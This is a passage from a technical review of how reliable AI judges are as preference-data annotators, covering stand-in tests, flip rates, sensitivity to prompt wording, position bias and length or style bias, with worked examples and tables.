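Their main result applies when a judge scores a model on tasks with right and wrong answers. If the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model gets the task right, $\rho^2$ can't exceed 0.5, so the AI labels can at best double the value of the human ones, however many AI labels there are. This limit applies to every unbiased method that uses random samples of right-or-wrong scores and treats the judge as a black box. In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions with expert verdicts, the multiplier stayed below two except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU it was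 often well below two.

This limit usually doesn't apply to objective labels. The equivalent of the model's score is the share of choices that follow the objective, which is often between 50% and 60%, and AI annotators are usually more accurate than that. If the choices split about evenly and the errors are random, $\rho$ is $1 - 2e$. The maximum multiplier is then about 5 at an error rate of 0.05, about 2.4 at 0.12, and less than 1.1 at 0.36. At that last rate, 100 human labels for factual correctness plus a million labels from Gemini would be worth fewer than 110 human labels alone.

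These figures leave out disagreement about relevance, which lowers the benefit. For structured formatting, Gemini agreed with people on relevance in 81% of pairs and on choice in 89%. Assuming that people see a difference in about 70% of pairs, as Gemini does, combining 300 human labels with AI labels for 10,000 pairs would give about the same precision as 500 human labels. The margin of error on strength would be about 0.07, compared with 0.09 for the 300 human labels alone. The published margin, which ignores annotator error, is less than 0.02. This rough calculation suggests that, for one of the easier objectives, an interval that accounts for annotator error could be about four times as wide as the published one.

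### Can an AI stand in for a human labeller?

Some researchers ask a different question: whether an AI is as good a labeller as one more person would be. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three people and typically 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled:

1. Leave out one person.
2. For each item, check whether the AI or that person agrees better with the remaining people. If they do equally well, both get credit.
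3. Test whether the AI does at least as well as the person, with an allowance because AI labels are cheaper. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
4. Repeat this for every person, correcting for the number of tests. The AI passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. Almost all the models passed on four of the datasets. With a plain prompt, none passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, which has expert ratings of machine-written summaries. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the majority verdict 68% of the time but didn't win against any of the three experts. When four worked examples were added to the prompt, two models passed on SummEval. Results also varied within datasets. For images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on features related to colour but struggled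 with shape. An annotator that passes for verbosity could fail for factual correctness, so each objective needs a separate test.

The study by Findeis and colleagues had enough pairs for this test but only two labellers. Crowdsourced data often have the opposite problem, with many labellers who each label few pairs. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes a study with 288 annotators who each rated 10 pairs, far too few per person for the win count to be informative.

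*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer test that does not require the same people to label every item. The test repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the AI's label, and compares the agreement among the three before and after. The AI passes if the test can rule out a rise in disagreement of more than 10%. About 100 items are often enough. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, the AI passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 when each model used its best prompting method. On CIFAR-10H, an image dataset with known correct answers, 8 of the 9 set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

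One of the datasets was MultiPref, though the labels compared were for which response is better overall. Agreement among the three human labels was 0.28, on a scale similar to kappa. Replacing one of them with a label from Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement to 0.33, while replacing it with one from GPT-5.6 Terra lowered agreement to 0.24.

Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2. The test's allowance grows as people disagree more, and in their simulations an AI that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. The two people in the study by Findeis and colleagues barely agreed beyond chance on when politeness or confidence was relevant, so an AI could pass on these objectives without being able to detect them. A pass would be much more informative for choosing between responses on verbosity or formatting, where the two people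 agreed well.

An AI that passes the test labels about as well as a person, but people also make errors, so its labels may still shrink or distort the strength score. The AI's errors are more troublesome because a single model applies the same habits to all 10,000 pairs, while many crowd workers will have different habits, some of which cancel out. If the human labels for the test come from a random sample of the dataset, a researcher can reuse them to correct the score. But neither the test nor the correction can detect a mistake that people and the AI share, such as taking the longer response for the more polite one.

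## Do the labels change with the prompt or a repeated run?

An AI annotator can label the same pair of responses differently if someone reruns the prompt, rewords it or changes its other contents. The responses stay the same in each case, so ideally the labels would too. When Findeis and colleagues repeated their runs, Gemini's agreement with people barely changed. Wording can have a much larger effect, even when two objectives seem to describe the same property.

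### Running the same prompt again

Findeis and colleagues ran their comparison with the human labels three times, using a different random seed each time. For single votes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the standard deviation across runs was at most 0.02 for relevance agreement and 0.04 for choice agreement. The 0.04 was for factual correctness, which has only about 19 relevant pairs, so one changed label moves choice agreement by at least five percentage points. With fewer pairs, results vary much more between runs. GPT-4o-mini with multi-vote had a standard deviation of 0.24 for following the output format, which would happen if there were two relevant pairs and it agreed with people on both in two runs and on only one in the third.

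These figures are agreement rates, which can stay the same while individual labels change, because a label that becomes wrong can offset one that becomes right. The multi-vote results suggest that individual labels do change. Requiring three identical votes raised Gemini's relevance agreement on confidence from 0.67 to 0.82. The rule can only turn a pick into "irrelevant", so the votes must have differed in at least roughly 15% of pairs. For concision, the same reasoning gives at least 17%. Chance may not be the only cause, because the toolkit shuffles the responses before each request and can use different prompts for repeated votes.

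Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured changes in individual verdicts directly, but for overall quality instead of a named objective. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged which of two responses was better, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. The flip rate is the share of runs that don't give the most common verdict:

$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

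The average flip rate was 13.6%, but the rate varied widely between tasks. The median was 4% for one model and 6% for the other, and around 30% of the tasks had no flips. For each model, 8 of the 29 tasks had a flip rate above 20%. GPT-4.1-mini reached 56% on one reasoning task. A rate above 50% is possible because a tie counts as a third verdict.

The chance that two runs disagree is higher than the flip rate. If a judge picks A in 90% of runs and B in 10%, the flip rate is 10%, but two runs will give different verdicts in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases.

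Yagubyan made the test deliberately hard by choosing pairs of good responses that were close in quality. When the judges scored them separately, the averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The main runs used a temperature of 1, which leaves some randomness in the model's output. A temperature of 0 reduced the flips but didn't eliminate them. The order of the responses also varied at random between runs, so some flips are probably due to position. Verdicts on which response has more bullet points should be more stable than these, though verdicts on which is slightly more polite may not be.

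If 13.6% of an objective's labels flipped at random from an otherwise correct answer, its measured strength would shrink to about 73% of the true value, by the formula for random errors.

Labels with low flip rates can still be wrong. Gemini's choice agreement on factual correctness stayed close to 0.64 across the three runs. A model that has learned a false claim will probably pick the response containing that claim every time. A temperature of 0 won't fix this, and neither will more runs, which only help with errors that vary from run to run.

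### Three votes instead of one

With multi-vote, which keeps a label only if three votes agree, Gemini's average choice agreement with people rises from 0.88 to 0.95, while its relevance agreement stays at 0.80. Choice agreement leaves out the pairs where the votes differ, so multi-vote is tested on easier pairs, and the rise is not good evidence that voting makes the labels more accurate.

A made-up example shows how large this selection effect can be. Suppose people see a difference in 100 pairs. The annotator always picks the right response in 70 of them and picks it 60% of the time in the other 30. A single vote per pair gets 70 + 18 = 88 pairs right on average. With three independent votes on each hard pair, all three are right in 0.6³ = 21.6% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.4³ = 6.4%. The unanimity rule therefore keeps about 8 of the 30 hard pairs and discards the other 22, while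 a majority vote would keep all 30.

| Method | Pairs with a label | Choice agreement | Share of true strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 100 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Majority of three | 100 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| All three must agree | 78 | 0.98 | 0.75 |

The annotator has the same ability in all three rows. Majority voting, which averages out random errors, adds one percentage point. Nearly all of the rise to 0.98 comes from discarding hard pairs.

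The last column assumes that people follow the objective equally often in easy and hard pairs. Discarded pairs add nothing to strength, so unanimous labels give a slightly weaker score than single votes despite their much higher choice agreement. In this example, a majority vote of the three labels would measure strength better. Unanimous labels are more useful for finding clear cases to read, or for estimating kappa among pairs with an obvious difference.

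Gemini's actual rise was smaller than in the example, perhaps because some of its errors recur in every vote. Almost 90% of the increase in the average came from three objectives: following the output format (0.67 to 1.00), factual correctness (0.64 to 0.78), and politeness (0.87 to 1.00). The gain on verbosity and formatting was only 0.02.

The unchanged relevance average also hides large movements in both directions:

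| Objective | Relevance agreement, one vote | Relevance agreement, multi-vote |
|---|---|---|
| makes more confident statements | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| more strictly follows the requested output format | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| is more polite | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| is more verbose | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| is more concise | 0.59 | 0.42 |

Multi-vote removes many of the labels for confidence where people saw no difference. For verbosity, formatting and concision, it mostly removes labels where people did see a difference, so a developer who cares about these three would do better with a single vote.

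More votes also help least when verdicts are least stable. If a verdict has a flip rate of 4%, a majority of three votes gives the less common answer 0.5% of the time. At a flip rate of 40%, it does so 35% of the time. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote needed an average of 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50 runs, and 15 for the least stable questions.

### Verbose and concise

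On the Chatbot Arena sample, "is more verbose" has a strength of 0.16 and "is more concise" has a strength of −0.09, whereas exact opposites would have strengths of equal size. The difference arises mainly because Gemini labels verbosity as relevant in 96% of pairs and concision in only 47%. Even ignoring the minus sign, the confidence intervals don't overlap, so a list that included only concision would make length look like a much weaker influence on voters.

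The gap may come from when Gemini applies the word "concise". It is a little odd to call a 900-word essay concise because the other essay has 1,000 words, though it is natural to call the longer one more verbose.

The other datasets are compatible with this explanation. Gemini marked concision as relevant in 66% of MultiPref pairs and 79% of PRISM pairs, compared with 96% and 94% for verbosity. PRISM's responses rarely differ in structured formatting, so they may be plainer and shorter, which would give Gemini more chances to call one concise. In all three datasets, kappa is also slightly larger in absolute value for concision than for verbosity, which would make sense if Gemini uses the word only for clearer differences, where people's choices are more consistent.

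Findeis and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing models with GPT-4o. They had two annotators, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, label the same responses. A positive score means the model shows the objective more than GPT-4o does.

| Model compared with GPT-4o | Verbose (Gemini labels) | Concise (Gemini labels) | Verbose (Claude labels) | Concise (Claude labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
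| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.85 | 0.79 | −0.85 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | −0.58 | 0.49 | −0.68 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | −0.27 | 0.54 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | −0.45 | 0.75 | −0.76 |

Gemini's scores for concision and verbosity are nearly equal and opposite when a model writes less than GPT-4o, as the two GPT-5 models do. For models that write more, the concision score is much weaker than the verbosity score. Gemini seems to label short responses as more concise than GPT-4o's, but often not to label GPT-4o's as more concise than even longer ones. Claude's scores are nearly symmetrical throughout.

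This looks like a systematic reading of the word "concise" rather than random inconsistency. It is still a measurement problem, because the human labellers, Claude and the three OpenAI annotators in the human study all seem to have treated the two objectives as near opposites. Even GPT-4o-mini, which agreed poorly with people, had almost the same relevance agreement for both objectives (0.52 and 0.53).

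A developer who wants to measure length should ask which response is longer, or count words. For objectives that a program can't count, such as politeness, labelling some pairs with an opposite such as "is more rude" would reveal a similar gap. A gap would show that the strength depends on the developer's choice of word. It wouldn't prove that either label is wrong, because a response can be less polite than another without being rude.

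### Rewording that keeps the meaning

Yagubyan also tested a smaller change than swapping a word for its opposite, using a second prompt that asked for the same thing with a different structure. Two judges were each run 20 times per prompt on each of ten questions. The most common verdict changed between prompts in five of the 20 pairs of judge and question (25%). Rewording may not have caused all five changes, because if a judge is almost evenly split on a question, its most common verdict could also change between two sets of 20 runs with the same prompt.

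Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, separate the two causes. They had 25 AI judges from six providers assess 880 items, each with two wordings of the same instruction. In one example, "Is this statement factually correct?" becomes "Is the following statement accurate?" Each judge saw both wordings twice, so the researchers could subtract its ordinary inconsistency:

$$\Delta\text{JSS} = \text{JSS}_{\text{para}} - \text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$$

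$\text{JSS}_{\text{para}}$ is how often the judge gives the same answer to two wordings of the prompt, and $\text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$ is how often it gives the same answer when the same wording is repeated. If a judge gives the same answer 97% of the time on a repeat and 90% of the time after rewording, the rewording lowers consistency by seven percentage points.

The subtraction can mislead when a judge is very inconsistent. A judge with figures of 70% and 68% would seem to lose only two points, although it is much less reliable. Bellibatlu and colleagues saw this with a judge run inside an agent harness, a program that manages a model's work. The judge appeared less sensitive to wording than when they called the same model directly, but only because it agreed with itself far less often. They therefore don't interpret results where agreement on a repeat is below 90%.

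The experiment covered three named criteria and one overall judgement:

- Factuality: is this statement correct?
- Coherence: how well does this summary hold together, from 1 to 5?
- Relevance: which of two passages better answers a query?
- Preference: which of two responses is better?

Rewording the prompt reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the loss exceeded the threshold the researchers had set for a practically meaningful effect. Coherence had the largest loss, roughly three times that of the next task, and this was the worst task for 14 of the 16 judges with interpretable results on every task. Within a single model family, larger models weren't reliably more stable.

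Coherence was the only task that asked for a rating. That is encouraging for objective labels, which ask for a choice between two responses. A five-point scale offers more ways to disagree, but that can't be the whole explanation, because coherence still had the largest loss after the researchers reduced its scale to two categories. Coherence may be a vaguer criterion than factual accuracy. If so, vague objectives such as "more actively engages with the user" could be sensitive to wording even when the annotator only chooses between two responses.

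Rewording a question can also easily change its meaning by accident. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one factuality prompt had reversed the meaning of the answers, so a judge that answered both prompts correctly appeared to contradict itself. The new prompts passed automatic checks for this kind of error, but such checks can't show that two prompts mean exactly the same thing to a reader.

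*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites research in which AI safety judges' verdicts on the same behaviour drifted after minor changes to the written criteria. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), judges score the same answer using five prompts with similar meanings. Another model then reads one of the prompts and predicts whether that prompt's score would match at least three of the five. A good prediction could help a developer avoid an unusual prompt, but a score that most prompts produce can still be wrong.

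Changing a prompt's wording or layout can greatly affect how models score on test questions. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study in which formatting alone changed accuracy by as much as 76 points on some benchmarks. They also cite a critique that attributes much of this sensitivity to rigid answer matching, which can mark a correct answer wrong because of its form. This is less likely to happen with an annotator that only has to return "A", "B", "Both" or "None", so the 76-point figure is a poor guide to how often its labels will change.

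### Other objectives and label names

Findeis and colleagues label all 40 objectives in one prompt, so the label for one objective could depend on the other objectives or on its place in the list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests the effect of order. Six AI judges scored stories on six criteria and summaries on four, with the criteria in different orders. Order had a statistically significant effect in 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion.

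The effects weren't always large. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the average score for a story criterion differed by 0.26 points on a five-point scale between its best and worst positions in the list, and the largest difference was 0.39. These judges scored one text at a time. Labels that compare two responses may be less sensitive to a criterion's position, because if it raises both scores equally, the same response still scores higher.

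That is a reason to take seriously Findeis and colleagues' hypothesis that anchoring is weaker in comparisons. But if earlier answers influence later ones, repeated runs with the same list might not reveal it, because the influence could be the same each time. The figures for agreement with people already include any such errors, but they don't show how much better separate prompts would do. The direct test would be to label a few hundred pairs both ways and compare the scores.

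*Autorubric* (2026), which presents a framework for grading with AI judges, more cautiously uses a separate request for each criterion, on the grounds that judges tend to mix up criteria when they assess several together. To limit the cost, it uses prompt caching, so the model doesn't have to fully reprocess text that requests share. This would suit preference pairs well, because the two responses make up most of the prompt and stay the same for every objective. The framework also lets a judge answer that it can't assess a criterion, which should produce fewer guesses than telling it to vote even if unsure.

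*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges scored differently when the experiments changed the order of the score descriptions, the names of the scores or the reference answer in the prompt. Some models were more sensitive to these changes than others. The paper recommends listing the scores from highest to lowest and naming them with letters or Roman numerals.

Feedback Forensics shuffles the responses so that an annotator's bias toward the letter A doesn't favour either one. Shuffling doesn't correct a tendency to answer "None" too often, which would lower strength in every run.

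### Rating one response or comparing two

A larger change is to rate each response separately instead of comparing them. Many researchers, including Findeis and colleagues, expect comparing to be easier than rating. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested this for overall quality with 33 people from a graduate computer science course and 720 pairs from an Anthropic dataset. Each person rated responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the same responses in pairs. Two different people labelled each pair.

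The two people agreed about equally well in direct comparisons (kappa 0.40) and in ratings converted into preferences (0.38). The same person reached the same verdict in both formats only 60% of the time (kappa 0.50), counting "no preference" as a verdict. Most pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format did not cause it in the other.

Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that comparing two responses and rating a single response may measure different things. This is plausible, because someone comparing responses may focus on how they differ, while someone rating one has to judge it against a general standard. But nobody repeated the same format, so the experiment doesn't show how much people would have changed their minds anyway. People judging overall quality can also care about accuracy one day and tone the next, which a named objective mostly prevents.

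The AI part of the study used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters. When the researchers asked four of them for labels directly, the labels from three had a correlation of only 0.20 to 0.25 with the human labels, and those from the smallest had none. The researchers also derived labels from perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. These labels matched people's comparisons better than they matched people's ratings. Perplexity labels from different models agreed with each other much more than with people, with a kappa above 0.8 for most pairs of models. Larger current models will probably agree with people better.

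## Does the order of the two responses matter?

An AI annotator that can't easily tell two responses apart may pick one because of its place in the prompt. Models differ greatly in how often they do this, and nearly all published measurements come from judgments of overall quality rather than named objectives. Feedback Forensics shuffles the responses, so this position bias weakens its scores without favouring either side. If a developer keeps the order fixed, the bias can push every score in one direction.

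### Swapping the responses

In the standard test, the annotator labels each pair twice, once in each order. An annotator that goes by the content picks the same response both times. If it picks the same position both times, it has chosen a different response each time, which *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls a position flip.

Suppose an annotator labels 100 pairs in both orders. It picks the same response twice in 70 pairs, the first slot twice in 25, and the second slot twice in 5. Its flip rate is 30%, and its lean towards the first slot is 25 − 5 = 20 percentage points. An annotator that guesses at random will flip in about half of all pairs, but it will have no lean because its flips will divide evenly between the two slots. Unlike a high flip rate, then, a clear lean can't be explained by ordinary inconsistency.

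In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening MT-Bench question twice, then asked AI judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 chose the same answer in both orders in 65% of cases. Claude-v1 did so in only 24%, and in 75% it picked whichever answer came first. The test was hard because the two answers came from the same model and were usually similar.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger study in *Judging the Judges*, with 15 judges, 22 tasks and more than 150,000 comparisons. It is separate from the 2026 paper on answer length that has the same main title. They also repeated prompts in the same order to help separate position bias from random inconsistency. Position bias depended heavily on the gap in quality between the two answers, but little on their difference in length.

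### Which models, and which pairs

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures the lean of 21 judges on MT-Bench as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts for the first slot. In the example above, the first slot gets 120 of the 200 verdicts, or 0.60, so this measure is 0.10, half the lean.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which produced the main labels in *Feedback Forensics*, had a bias of 0.125. If all its verdicts picked a side, it must have chosen the same slot in both orders for at least 25% of pairs. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had the largest bias, at 0.192, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest, at 0.002. A judge can score near zero and still be inconsistent, because flips towards the first slot cancel out flips towards the second. Reasoning models generally had less bias than small, cheap ones. The researchers had predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 would all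 score below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038.

The measure also doesn't show which position a judge favours. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports this for three judges on SummEval. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting answers in 908 comparisons. It picked whichever text came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second text, by 273 to 27. DeepSeek V4 Flash had far fewer conflicts, split more evenly at 68 to 38.

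In Yagubyan's tests of overall quality, GPT-4o-mini instead favored the first response, which won most runs on 21 of 29 questions. With GPT-4.1-mini, it did so on 17, which could easily be chance. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will favor the same position on different tasks.

Flip rates vary just as widely. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compares three models on 1,120 pairs of answers. When the two answers were swapped, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's judgments were inconsistent in 25.3% of pairs, a small Qwen model's in 44.4%, and Llama 3 8B's in 76.2%. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini picked the same position in both orders for 78.7% of pairs in one set of long responses. Random guessing would give about 50%, so position seems to have determined the model's choice in most of these pairs.

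Position bias depends on the responses as well as the model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that the bias is most pronounced when the two responses are close in quality. Lech Mazur (2026) tested an extreme case, pairs of nearly identical stories. When the order was swapped, the median model changed its preference in 45% of the pairs where it gave a clear answer both times, and GPT-5.4 did so in 66%. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest rate, at 20%, but gave clear answers for only 55% of pairs.

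These last figures are less serious than they look. When two stories are almost the same, neither is much better than the other, and a judge that has to choose needs some way to break the tie. Flips matter more when the responses clearly differ, and they are less common in those pairs.

### What is known about named objectives

How close two responses are depends on the objective being judged. Two equally good essays may be hard to rank for quality, but if one is twice as long, the annotator can easily tell which is more verbose. Order should therefore matter less for objectives on which the responses clearly differ, and more for objectives such as politeness or confidence when the responses differ only slightly.

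There seem to be no published flip rates for the objectives on the *Feedback Forensics* list, but the agreement figures from Findeis and colleagues give a rough upper limit on the share of labels that depend only on position. Because they shuffle the responses, such a label will be wrong about half the time. If the human labels are right, the share of these labels can't be much more than twice the annotator's error rate.

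| Objective | Choice agreement, single-vote Gemini | Largest share of labels that position could explain |
|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.95 | 10% |
| has more structured formatting | 0.89 | 22% |
| is more polite | 0.87 | 26% |
| makes more confident statements | 0.84 | 32% |
| is more factually correct | 0.64 | 72% |

The true shares are probably well below these limits, because Gemini also makes errors unrelated to position. The limit for verbosity is well below the 25% minimum for the same model's verdicts on overall quality, which suggests that position has less influence on an objective this easy to see. The limit for factual correctness rules out very little.

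These limits don't cover pairs where people saw no difference, which choice agreement leaves out. Position is most likely to decide the label in those pairs, because the annotator has to vote even when it is unsure.

The November 2026 rerun of the human comparison includes votes with the responses in both orders, so it could provide the first direct figures on how position affects each objective. Its public description doesn't include the flip rates needed to measure this effect.

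The flip rates, once available, will be fairly rough. With 101 pairs, a flip rate of 20% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Some flips will also be random inconsistency, because each annotator voted only once per order. The direction of the flips will help to distinguish this from an effect of order. If 15 of 20 flips favoured the first slot, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. The rerun will show very little about refusals, because the human labels mark a difference in only about five pairs.

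### Random order and fixed order

In a hypothetical example, an annotator picks the response shown first in 20% of pairs, regardless of content, and labels the other 80% correctly. The two responses in every pair differ on the objective.

If the program shuffles the responses, half of the position-based labels will be right by chance. The annotator is then wrong in 10% of pairs, and by the formula for random errors its measured kappa is 80% of the true value, so a true kappa of 0.24 becomes 0.19. The score keeps the right sign, and an objective that people don't care about still scores about zero.

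Shuffling balances the errors only on average. In a sample of 10,000 pairs with 2,000 position-based labels, chance can still move kappa by about 0.01 in either direction. In a sample of 100 pairs with 20 such labels, it can move kappa by about 0.09.

Now suppose that a developer labels MultiPref without shuffling. People preferred the second stored response in 77% of the recorded choices, so a label that always goes to the first response will match the choice 23% of the time and contradict it 77% of the time. These labels make up 20% of the total, so they add

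$$0.20 \times (0.23 - 0.77) \approx -0.11$$

and the measured kappa is

$$\kappa_{\text{measured}} = 0.8\,\kappa_{\text{true}} - 0.11$$

This assumes that the 20% of pairs are otherwise typical of the dataset.

| True kappa | Measured, random order | Measured, fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.11 |
| −0.24 | −0.19 | −0.30 |

With the fixed order, an objective that people mildly favour looks like one they mildly dislike. Opposite objectives also no longer get equal and opposite scores. If the true kappas for verbosity and concision were 0.24 and −0.24, the developer would see 0.08 and −0.30, and might wrongly conclude that people strongly dislike short answers but don't care much for long ones. Adding more pairs wouldn't remove the shift. An annotator that favoured the second slot equally often would shift every score by +0.11 instead.

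A fixed order distorts the results even more when the toolkit describes a model, because the target's response is always stored in the same position. If that response came first in every prompt, the same annotator would add 0.20 to the target's kappa on every objective. A model that was neither more formal nor more casual than its rivals would score 0.20 on both objectives.

Shuffling keeps these shifts out of the published scores in *Feedback Forensics*. Without it, chance agreement would also no longer be fixed at 0.5.

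### Comparing the remedies

Shuffling costs nothing extra. The main alternative is to ask for labels in both orders, which doubles the number of requests. The developer can then drop the pairs where the two labels disagree, or keep both labels and average them. Here is what each method does with the annotator from the example, again with a true kappa of 0.24:

| Method | Requests per pair | Relevance | Kappa | Strength |
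|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | 1 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Both orders, disagreements dropped | 2 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Both orders, both labels counted | 2 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Strength is the same in all three rows. In 20% of pairs, the annotator's answers contain no information about the responses, and no way of combining them can recover it. Dropping those pairs corrects kappa but lowers relevance by the same factor. The correction assumes that people follow the objective as often in the remaining pairs as in the dropped ones. In practice, the remaining pairs tend to have clearer differences, so kappa could end up too high.

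Labelling each pair in both orders removes the random variation from shuffling, which narrows the margin of error on strength by about 10% in this example. Labelling twice as many pairs once each would take the same number of labels and narrow it by about 30%. Random order is therefore the better choice for a large dataset with pairs to spare. Using both orders makes more sense for a small dataset, or when the developer wants to know the flip rate.

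Dropping disagreements also makes relevance depend on how consistent the annotator is, when it should measure only how often the responses differ. *WARP* (2026) counts inconsistent verdicts on overall quality as ties, and its tie rate was 46% for Claude Sonnet 4 and between 63% and 71% for DeepSeek v3.2. Some of these may be genuine ties, but if objective labels were similarly inconsistent, relevance could differ greatly between two annotators labeling the same responses.

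In 2023, Zheng and colleagues proposed having the judge compare each pair in both orders and calling it a tie if the two verdicts disagree. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey, describes this rule as widely adopted for generating preference data. *JudgeLM* (2023) argues that it doubles the evaluation time without making the judge more reliable. It proposes instead training the judge on copies of the same pairs in swapped order, so that the judge learns to ignore position. Only developers who train their own annotator can use this method.

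The toolkit's multi-vote option catches some position-based labels as a side effect. It sends three requests and shuffles the responses before each one. A label that depends only on position will be unanimous only if all three orders are the same, and the chance of that is one in four. Two requests, one in each order, would catch every such label.

Averaging is more useful if the annotator gives probabilities instead of letters. Suppose it gives response A a 90% chance of being more polite when A comes first, and 30% when A comes second. The two letters would conflict, but the average is 60%, which still favors A. *Hearing the Order* (2025), a study of audio models, notes that averaging predictions over different orders has consistently reduced position bias in text models, but takes extra computation. The *Feedback Forensics* prompt returns only letters, so a developer would have to get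 the probabilities from the model, if the provider allows it, or estimate them from repeated votes.

Prompting judges to answer without first writing out their reasoning may also help. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports fewer extreme disagreements between the two orders when judges answered this way. The *Feedback Forensics* annotator already does so, although for factual correctness the harm from skipping the reasoning may outweigh the benefit of more consistent answers.

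Relabelling a dataset that was labelled in a fixed order may be too expensive. *DIAL* (2026) presents a method that instead estimates and corrects for each judge's bias towards one position, using some human labels as well. In one test, the researchers kept every judgement in the original order but only 5% of the swapped ones. Their method remained stable as the orders became less balanced, while methods that ignored order got worse. *Will the Judge Flip?* explores whether a model's internal activations during the first request can predict if its verdict would change when the order is swapped, which would avoid the second request. This requires access to those activations, so it wouldn't work for an annotator like Gemini, which developers can reach only through Google's service.

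## Do length and style affect labels for other objectives?

An AI annotator asked to pick the more factually correct response may instead pick the one that is longer, better formatted or better overall. Gemini tends to label longer and better-formatted responses as more factually correct. This tendency is probably partly accurate, because careful answers are often longer, but the published evidence doesn't show how much of it is error.

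An annotator's bias toward longer responses matters only when it is labeling an objective other than length. An annotator that always picked the longer response would label "is more verbose" perfectly. But if its labels for politeness also followed length, and people preferred longer responses, politeness would score too high, like the false strength of 0.06 in the earlier example.

### Five criteria and one verdict

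*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) studied how AI judges combine several criteria. The researchers used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. They changed the prompt to ask for an overall preference and a preference on each of five criteria, without telling the judge how much each criterion should count. They then calculated how closely scores on each criterion followed the overall scores across a range of models, many of them versions of Llama 3 8B. The table shows the average for four judges.

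| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges gave most weight to style and completeness. Because "style" is vague, a judge may also rate a response's style higher because it already favours the response. The correlations compare whole models, and a model that gives better answers will do well on several criteria even if the judge assesses each separately.

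Concision is the exception. Its correlation would also have been high if the judges had copied their overall verdict onto every criterion, so they must have assessed it at least partly on its own. This is encouraging for objectives that are as easy to see as length.

The researchers also edited the top-scoring model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. GPT-4o-mini wrote the bland, concise and sarcastic versions, with instructions to keep every factual claim. For the wrong versions, the researchers changed one important fact in each answer, for instance by changing "always" to "never".

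| Edit | Loss in overall score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| As concise as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

These losses are relative to the original score, so a model that originally won 50% of its comparisons would win about 44% with the factual errors and 2% with the sarcasm. Most people would also dislike an obnoxious answer, and one wrong fact in a long answer is easy to miss. The penalty for concision is harder to defend, although extremely compressed answers can be hard to read.

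The experiment shows that style can outweigh accuracy in an overall verdict. For objective labels, it would be more useful to know how much the correctness score fell when an edit changed only the tone or length. The judges date from 2023 and 2024, so these effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

### Which labels go together

Findeis and colleagues compared the labels for different objectives on the Chatbot Arena sample. For every two objectives, they calculated Cohen's kappa between the two sets of labels, using only the response pairs where the annotator found both objectives relevant. They also reported the overlap, which is the number of response pairs where both objectives were relevant divided by the number where at least one was.

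A kappa between two objectives covers only the pairs where both are relevant. Gemini found verbosity relevant in 96% of pairs and factual correctness in 30%, so the kappa between them covers between 26% and 30% of the dataset.

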